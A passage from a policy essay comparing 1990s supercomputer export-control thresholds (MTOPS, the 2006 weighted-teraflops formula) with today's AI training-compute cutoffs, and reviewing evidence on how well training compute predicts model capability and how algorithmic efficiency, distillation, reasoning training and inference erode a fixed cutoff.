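GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for the Stanford study's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were loose, putting the number of machines at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions, because the main producing countries had similar controls.

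This last finding weakens the argument of Goodman and his co-authors less than it seems to, because they had not relied only on foreign manufacturers. They also expected American machines to leak through resale, and sellers to lose track of older ones about two years after a model came out. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, later described a flourishing market in new and used machines, some sold by mail order. But GAO was right that nobody had measured the leakage or the cost of stopping it, and the lower bound depended on both.

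The upper bound was less well supported. The Stanford team had examined American military applications because the government could not tell them what other countries were doing with such computers. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 change because, a former official said, nobody had asked it to. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risks two and a half years after the change. It concluded that powerful computers could help China's weapons programme most, particularly if a test ban forced its designers to rely on simulation. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level considered uncontrollable in their own study.

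After the 1996 change, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. Some machines went to China and Russia without licences, including 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Later limits followed the market closely. In August 2000 the administration expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and it raised the limit from 20,000 to 28,000. The 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them above the old limit. The president's report to Congress discussed 22 of the 172.

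The January 2002 limit had a similar origin. The administration chose 190,000 MTOPS because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be common within months. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report named as makers of such servers and found that only one, Unisys, was producing them (*Export Controls*, 2002). A market research firm found that no company had shipped any in the first quarter of the year. The forecast came from the industry that wanted the limit raised. In this case the government had probably set the limit above the real lower bound, and it gave up control over machines that China would have had difficulty building from smaller ones.

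A limit based on the market appeals to officials because they can look up what companies sell. They had much less information for basing a limit on military usefulness. According to a statement from the late 1990s on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, the security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computing power that was useful to a military and computing power that was not. If that was true, there was no sharp upper bound, and each increase in the limit allowed exports of slightly more militarily useful computers. Officials could still have estimated how much more.

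### A number in a statute

Congress distrusted these increases and wrote a threshold into law in November 1997. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If one of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The government also had to check on every such computer after delivery.

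The president could raise the notification level only after reporting to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers up to the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect six months later.

Computers improved faster than this procedure could raise the level. American companies were soon planning to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS. In July 1999 President Clinton proposed raising the level to 6,500. The wait ended on 1 February 2000, and on the same day the administration proposed 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later the administration announced 28,000, which could not take effect until February 2001. For most of this period, exporters were giving notice of computers that the government had already decided should be exempt.

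The delivery checks also worked poorly. In January 2002, there was a backlog of about 700 checks, including some on computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled. An inspector could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

By January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the act required him to keep them. Around that time, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended dropping MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's requirements. Some defenders of MTOPS admitted it was flawed but argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, which is also the main argument for compute cutoffs in AI.

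One advantage of the act was that it made the administration put its reasons in writing, so GAO could check them. But it didn't ensure that the reasons were good. GAO found the president's reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

The problem with static limits was already known when Congress chose a fixed number in 1997. Six years earlier, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured an index that would change with the technology.

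### The formula of 2006

BIS finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on a new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls it adjusted peak performance and expresses it in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind most useful for scientific work. For a machine with one type of processor, the calculation is:

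adjusted peak performance = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. BIS set the limit at 0.75 WT, so a vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine built from non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion.

The weights were a rough estimate of how well each design performed on real problems, but they also reflected how easily governments could control each one. Governments could control vector machines because only a few companies built them, and they built them to order. Ordinary processors were too widely available to control, and China already had clusters of them on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. BIS cited those clusters as a reason for setting the limit where it did. In effect, it had adopted the idea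 of the lower bound and set a different one for each type of machine.

The new formula also ignored calculations with short numbers, because these had inflated the scientific ratings of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. That made sense in 2006, but developers now train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a measure that left them out would miss most of what an AI chip does. TPP counts them again. A formula that suits one generation of applications can be badly wrong for the next, even if officials keep the limit up to date.

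### What carries over to AI chips

The two-bound test applies almost unchanged to the threshold of 10^26 operations that BIS chose in January 2025. One of BIS's two reasons, the spread of weaker models abroad, corresponds to the lower bound. The other, the danger expected from the next generation of models, corresponds to the upper bound, although it was a forecast. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open model would have moved the lower bound automatically, much as the 1991 appendix had suggested. As in the 1990s, BIS had better evidence about what was available than about what was dangerous.

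Supply is the biggest difference. The lower bound for computers rose quickly because powerful machines increasingly used the same processors as millions of office PCs. A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. This concentration gives the United States and its allies a better chance of keeping the lower bound down, but they don't control the chips that China makes for itself, which count equally towards it.

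Clustering is also less of a loophole for very large training runs than it was under the MTOPS limits. If their ratings are simply added up, about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 equalled 70,000 MTOPS, and nobody could hope to track 20 PCs. A 30-day run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 100,000 H100s, which are much harder to buy and house unnoticed. The cutoff of November 2026, at about 760 H100s, is closer to the old problem of clusters too small to track, but it covers linked data centres together, which the MTOPS formula could not do for a network.

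Rapid growth in compute makes a fixed threshold even harder to defend now. The chip caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have doubled every eight months, while the computer speed limit doubled every year on average between 1992 and 2002. If the compute needed for frontier training also doubled every eight months, it would grow by nearly 70% during a six-month wait like the one Congress imposed in 1997.

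## Does training compute predict what a model can do?

The speed limits in 1990s export controls measured how fast a computer could do arithmetic. Training compute is a less direct measure of capability, because it counts the operations used to make a model rather than anything the model does. A government that uses it as a cutoff assumes that more training compute produces a more capable model. A fair test of that assumption compares models of about the same date, because developers get more capability out of each operation every year.

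### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's size and training data to its error. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, build on one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. In the usual notation it is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

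L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to their data. E is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

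The loss measures how well a model predicts text. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between size and data, lowers the loss to 1.86. This raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%.

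Developers can predict that improvement quite well before they train the model, but it is much harder to predict how any particular skill will change. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with, say, organic chemistry, so a model could become much better at chemistry while its loss barely moved.

Many tasks are also all-or-nothing. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Accuracy on each step improves gradually, but someone who tests only the finished task sees the ability appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about tests that accept only an exact answer. They add that a finer measure might give advance warning, but that finding the right one is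 hard. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, performance improved again at still larger sizes.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, followed a similar pattern. Denain (2025) plotted them against compute in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The formula for loss does not predict a change at 10^24 FLOP.

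### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's 2024 defence of compute cutoffs begins with the claim that training compute correlates with loss, and loss with capability. They call this the most important feature of training compute and perhaps the most controversial. Much of their argument, though, is about practical advantages of compute that a better measure of capability might lack.

A regulator can know how much compute a model's training will use before there is a model to test. A large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so developers calculate the compute beforehand from the planned architecture and amount of data. A government can therefore require, for example, stronger protection against theft while training is still under way.

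In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the customer's data or design. In practice, governments still rely on self-reported figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments cannot tell whether a developer has left out a run or split one across reporting boundaries.

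A developer who cuts training compute to stay below a cutoff, with the same architecture and training method, gets a worse model. A benchmark is easier to manipulate, since a developer could lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less useful. Using more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rather low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A high cutoff therefore doesn't affect university groups and small companies.

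They acknowledge that scaling laws summarize past results and could stop holding if developers moved away from deep learning or if pre-training became less important. Improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, so they suggest that regulators might leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten. But they do not expect such improvements to let a model overtake others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

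### Hooker's objections

The fullest critique of this reasoning is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that makes language models. She granted that a count of operations is attractive because it stays the same whatever hardware a developer uses and cloud companies could probably infer it. But she argued that it indicates much less about the finished model than governments supposed.

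Her evidence came partly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with open weights. Over two years the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77%. More and more models above that size scored below the best small model of the day. Hooker named some of the losers. Llama-3 8B, Gemma 27B and Command R 35B all "easily" beat Falcon 180B, she wrote, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. (The number in each name is the parameter count in billions.)

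She attributed these upsets to better data, better training methods and better architectures, any of which can substitute for compute. In her account, scale still helped, but inefficiently, because small models learn common patterns early and large models use much of their extra capacity on rare cases. The compute needed also varies with the kind of model. A multilingual model needs more for each language it covers, and a code model typically needs less than a general one, so models trained with the same total compute can have quite different abilities.

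Hooker's second objection was that scaling laws had an uneven record of predicting what models can do. Researchers had shown that the laws hold for loss, but results for specific tasks were often inconsistent, and some abilities followed irregular curves. Code generation was an exception, improving fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Because each data point requires training an expensive model, researchers often fitted their laws to fewer than 100 points. A company planning its next training run needs to extrapolate only a short way, but a government setting a lasting threshold needs to know what will happen at scales nobody has tried.

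Hooker therefore argued that nobody could justify 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number, and no government had tried. Heim and Koessler offered a partial answer in the same year. In mid-2024, frontier models had used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the European threshold covered the current frontier and the American one covered the next generation. This explains the numbers as a choice about which generation to examine, but Hooker was right on the remaining point, since it does not show that any ability appears at either threshold.

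Researchers still disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the literature and describes a third group that accepts compute only together with more direct measures of risk.

### Checking the examples

In the leaderboard comparison, Hooker sorts models by parameter count, but the rules set cutoffs in operations. The formula C ≈ 6ND converts parameters into operations, using the developers' published token counts. The last column applies Hoffmann's formula with the constants above. It is only a rough guide because the developers used different data and tokenized text differently.

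| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.89 |

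BLOOM is a poor example. It has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers trained it on so little text that it used only about half the compute. It ranks last of the four under Hoffmann's formula. Hooker actually compared BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, for which Cohere gave no token count. A model of that size would match BLOOM's compute after about 8 trillion tokens, which was not unusual by 2024. BLOOM's weaker performance may therefore be what scaling laws predict.

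Falcon is a better example. Its developers used about five times the compute of Llama-3 8B and nearly twice that of Gemma 2 27B, and the formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon than for either. If both smaller models outperform Falcon, ranking the three by compute gives the wrong order. Hooker gives no scores for these pairs, so the margin is unclear and could well depend on the test.

Both comparisons are confounded by time, since Falcon and Llama-3 8B are seven months apart and BLOOM and Aya are nearly two years apart. All four models also fall below 10^25 FLOP. They show that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order, but no government's threshold would have misclassified any of them, because all four fall below every such threshold.

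### Hundreds of models at once

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT, assembled a much larger sample, 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Their regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of the developer and the release period. Because each of the three release periods lasts only nine to twelve months, this comes close to comparing models released on the same date.

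With those other effects held constant, a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Among the larger models from major developers, the gain was smaller, from 50% to about 61%. This smaller gain matters for a cutoff because governments usually place cutoffs among the largest models.

The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explains by averaging its contribution over every order in which they could add the factors. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among 122 models from major developers. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models and not explained by compute, date or developer.

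The same result looks more worrying when expressed in operations. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile, even after the researchers adjusted for developer and date. If these differences follow a bell curve, a model with five times the compute of another model released by the same company around the same time would outscore it about 78% of the time. This rises to 87% with ten times the compute and 99% with a hundred times. Falcon's defeat is therefore not very surprising, since a model with five times the compute should lose about one in five comparisons, and more often when the two models come from different companies.

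The study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems to support a cutoff. However, the figure comes from breaking down the scores of two models, the best from the first period (Llama 2 70B) and the best from the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), rather than from a correlation across many frontier models. It also depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10^27. tmychow's newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26 operations.

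The two estimates differ by a factor of 20. With the higher estimate, extra compute explains more than the whole improvement between the two models, and GPT-4.5 looks inefficient. With the lower estimate and the same slope, extra compute explains about three quarters of the improvement. Compute remains the largest influence either way. The researchers also repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from that source. Scaling was still the largest influence, though this excluded some of the most important closed models.

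### Ceilings and typical scores

A regulator worried about missing a dangerous model cares more about the best model at a given level of compute than the typical one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, including many that other developers had fine-tuned. For each of six tests, they estimated how top scores vary with pre-training compute by fitting a curve to the score that 98% of models at each compute level fall below.

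The best score attainable after fine-tuning rose consistently with training compute, even though models with more compute quite often scored below models with less before fine-tuning. The researchers fitted a curve to this ceiling using one period's models, intending 98% of models to fall under it, and then checked it against the next period's models. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models under the old curve was within two percentage points of 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because its ceiling kept rising from one period to the next.

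For broad academic knowledge, these results would let a government say with some confidence what a model below a given cutoff could *not* do, at least for the next few months. But the researchers checked their curves only within the range of compute they had observed, so the results don't support a cutoff set above every existing model, as the American one was in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated Hooker's comparison of small and large models. Her finding held up for competition mathematics, where the best 13-billion-parameter models can now score about 94%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, they score only about 52%, and larger models keep their advantage. This fits Hooker's remark that extra scale goes into learning rare cases, since such a test includes many of them.

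### One number for general ability

Results vary so much between tests that Epoch AI combines them into a single index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and apply it to 179 models and 38 tests. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's general capability and the test's difficulty, then find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 known scores. They used no information about compute in the fit, yet the estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute.

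The slope of that line is uncertain. It was estimated separately within three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, to keep training methods constant. A tenfold increase in compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 points of capability, and 0.39 on average. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of 0.49, which is a little more than the average slope predicts for a tenfold increase in compute. tmychow reached a similar conclusion by using eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of 2024, to predict GPT-4.5's performance. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

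In August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after pre-training. It scores 2.65 on its high reasoning setting. At the average Llama slope, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to reach that score through scale alone. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 was probably a temporary exception to the trend towards larger training runs. Even so, any cutoff between the two models' compute totals would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

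A single index also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI found that scores on individual tests have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the lowest is 0.46, and the index is partly made from those same scores. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming test than their general capability predicts and worse on one that involves images. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from the previous autumn, although GPT-4.5 is slightly ahead of that model in Ho and colleagues' index. Zhang and colleagues found that three dimensions of ability captured about 95% of the variation in their six tests, but only the largest rose clearly with compute.

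Most of this evidence predates the models of 2026. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the extra compute these models use at inference. Denain had to omit many of the best models because their training compute had not been estimated. In an online discussion of its index, Epoch AI explained that compute figures for closed models are scarce, especially for recent ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pre-training compute as still important, but says later training and inference now matter more relative to it. The spread among today's frontier models is therefore probably wider than these studies measured.

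### Accuracy on the day it is set

The 41-fold spread allows a rough estimate of how often a new cutoff would be wrong. Suppose a government wants to catch every model that performs at least as well as the average model trained with the cutoff amount of compute. The figures below again assume a bell curve and apply to models from one developer at one date.

| Training compute, relative to the cutoff | Chance that the model reaches the target performance |
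|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% |
| One fifth | 13% |
| Half | 32% |
| Twice | 68% |
| Five times | 87% |
| Ten times | 94% |

These percentages are the false-negative rates below the cutoff, and subtracting them from 100% gives the false-positive rates above it. A model trained with half the cutoff compute has almost a one-in-three chance of being capable enough that the cutoff should catch it, while a model trained with a tenth has about a one-in-18 chance. On a mathematics test, where Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold spread in efficiency, the chance at a tenth of the cutoff would be about one in eight.

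Whether a cutoff works at the start therefore depends on where models' training compute falls relative to it. Nearly all of the thousands of models on public leaderboards used a small fraction of 10^26 operations, and the cutoff cleared them with few mistakes. Compute is a good measure for this kind of pre-screening, which *Beyond Training* also describes as useful, and it takes almost no effort to apply.

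In January 2025, BIS wanted the 10^26 cutoff to separate one frontier generation from the next, which is a harder task. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount of compute, and GPT-4.5, released the following month, had used about twice as much as the cutoff if the lower estimate is right. For gaps of those sizes, the table implies errors of roughly 13% and 32%, before accounting for differences between companies or later efficiency gains that change what a given amount of compute can achieve.

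## Why does a fixed cutoff lose accuracy over time?

Those error rates describe a cutoff on the day a government sets it. The cutoff then stays fixed while developers find ways to reach the same ability with less training. They improve their algorithms and data, move computation into stages that the official count underweights or excludes, and run finished models longer on each problem. As a result, more and more models below the cutoff can do what once required a model above it.

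### How fast does the required compute fall?

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little training compute a developer needs for a given level of capability. Researchers express its improvement as a yearly factor, g. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose training a model with a certain ability took 10^26 operations in January 2025, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. By December 2026, 23 months later, it would have fallen by a factor of about 8.2 (3^(23/12)). A developer could then produce the same ability with roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the American cutoff and just above the European one.

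A threefold fall is near the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Epoch AI's early 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects results that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year when their error bars are included. Researchers have mostly used two methods, and both have serious weaknesses.

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and plots their training compute against their release dates. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach that level falls each year. A level seldom has more than a handful of these models, so an unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training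 compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold reduction would give a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to a public index of model scores. MIRI advocates an international halt to frontier AI development. The 60 in the title is a weighted average over many capability levels, and it means that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The weights are subjective, and the result depends heavily on them. Epoch AI's review lists the median for this analysis as 16 times a year and Scher's overall guess as 20.

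The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once, relating capability to compute and release date. This uses more of the data, but it usually requires assuming that all companies are equally efficient at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's review, whose author made that assumption in an earlier paper, reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

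Ho and colleagues used their capability index to estimate progress in two ways. Their equation implied that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year. They also measured how much models improved at a fixed amount of compute, and found a median gain of about 0.4 points a year. In the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 points on average, so a year of progress improved models about as much as ten times the compute. However, the individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, which by the same conversion is equivalent to an increase in compute of anywhere from less than twofold to more than ten-thousandfold.

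The table gives the main estimates, mostly as Epoch AI's review lists them. The last column applies the formula to an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range given | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 (pre-training only) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | 1.2 × 10^25 |
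| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| MIRI's headline figure | 60× | none | 4 × 10^22 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 300, which leaves an official who must set a single cutoff with a lot of uncertainty. Some evidence from outside these datasets supports the lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see unpublished results. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but does much better on a test of academic knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI's review estimates a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Developers train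 their models towards popular tests, so all of these estimates may be somewhat too high as measures of practical ability.

Heim and Koessler suggested a tenfold safety margin. Even at threefold a year, efficiency gains would use it up in 25 months, which is fast for a regulation. At tenfold a year, they would use it up in 12 months.

The data-centre cutoff of November 2026 has the same problem, although it limits chips rather than training compute. A customer with just under 12,000,000 TPP would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, that customer would now need only about 15 months to reach the ability that required 10^26 operations in January 2025. If it falls tenfold each year, the customer would need about seven weeks. These estimates assume that the customer knows the best current methods, which frontier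 companies try to keep secret.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. To reach the same loss, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates that at 10^23 operations, this and later improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000.

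On this account, a few important discoveries grew more valuable because developers kept training larger models. Most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the switch to transformers and the later finding that developers should train smaller models on more data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the improvement would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

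A developer trying to stay below a cutoff trains at a smaller scale. If the savings are smaller at smaller scales, the compute needed for an old ability will fall more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Developers had also made both changes before any government set a compute cutoff, so a regulator can't assume that gains of that size will recur.

But there is little evidence for scale dependence at the sizes governments care about. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They did not measure improvements made after pre-training or test the effect of better data experimentally. Epoch AI points out in its review that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale can. Even at 10^23 operations, the paper's results imply a 2.2-fold improvement a year,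 which would reduce a requirement of 10^26 operations to about 2.2 × 10^25 over the same 23 months.

### Training compute that the total undervalues

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Counting pre-training alone therefore gave nearly the same total as counting every stage. In late 2024, developers began to use reasoning training on a large scale. In this stage, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and developers adjust its weights to favour the kinds of reasoning that succeed.

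The joint article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. According to the article, the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published the figures. It predicts that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference.

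In Denain's analysis, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a rise of 29 points would have needed more than 200 times as much compute through scale alone. Reasoning training accounts for only part of that rise, because o1 also uses more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) more cautiously estimates that reasoning training let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

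Both the European rules and the Biden order counted training operations after pre-training, including reasoning training, toward the total. However, a total gives each operation the same weight, and for a while an operation spent on reasoning training improved a model far more than one spent on pre-training. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would have left out reasoning training.

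This source of error may have been mostly a single large change. In 2025, developers were increasing reasoning compute about tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, two such increases make the two equal, and any further increase noticeably raises the total. Epoch AI therefore expected that this pace could not last much longer than a year. A regulator who corrected for the change once, by about a factor of ten, might not have to repeat the correction every year.

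### Training compute that the total leaves out

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", but regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early student model, had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher and took 3% as much compute to train, but kept 97% of the teacher's performance. Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth.

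Distillation can weaken an export control even though it doesn't advance the frontier by itself, since someone has to train the teacher model first. A compute cutoff could cover the teacher but miss a student model that has nearly the same abilities, is cheaper to run and is easier to copy.

Developers also train models on text that other models have written, known as synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took computation equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. The European rules count most such computation, but the Biden order did not. Leaving out that much would matter only for models already close to a cutoff. But developers now use models to generate more than text. The Chinese company Moonshot had models generate practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it isn't obvious which parts of that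 computation should count toward the total.

A developer may also generate millions of answers to train and run a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The joint article found that existing rules don't count this computation at all. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a system of this kind for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

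Multiplying these effects by the efficiency estimates in the earlier table would count some of the same gains twice. When a student model does well on little compute and nobody counts the teacher model's compute, the result looks like a gain in algorithmic efficiency. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data made by larger models. The estimates therefore already include part of the uncounted compute. They are acceptable for a regulator who asks only how many reported operations an ability now takes, but misleading for one who wants to know what a country could do without access to a teacher model.

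### Inference and tools

A user can get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and a program can check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Generating many answers and checking them for a good one takes very little computation compared with a training cutoff. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^15 operations to write an answer of 10,000 tokens. A hundred answers take 2 × 10^17, which is two billionths of 10^26. Eight H100s at 10% of their peak speed would finish in about four minutes. The method works less well when answers are hard to check, and attempts are seldom independent because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

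*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey, describes four ways to get frontier abilities from a model that stays below a training cutoff. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model that has already been trained, or use more compute for inference. Only the last adds no training operations, and the survey found no duties attached to inference under any existing training-compute regime. As an illustration, the survey suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Nobody has measured a reduction that large for frontier abilities in general.

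The survey goes further and rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier. This is correct if it means that training compute is not the only influence. However, Mertens and colleagues found it to be the largest influence. They had to leave out reasoning models, so their result can't show how much inference has since changed the importance of training compute.

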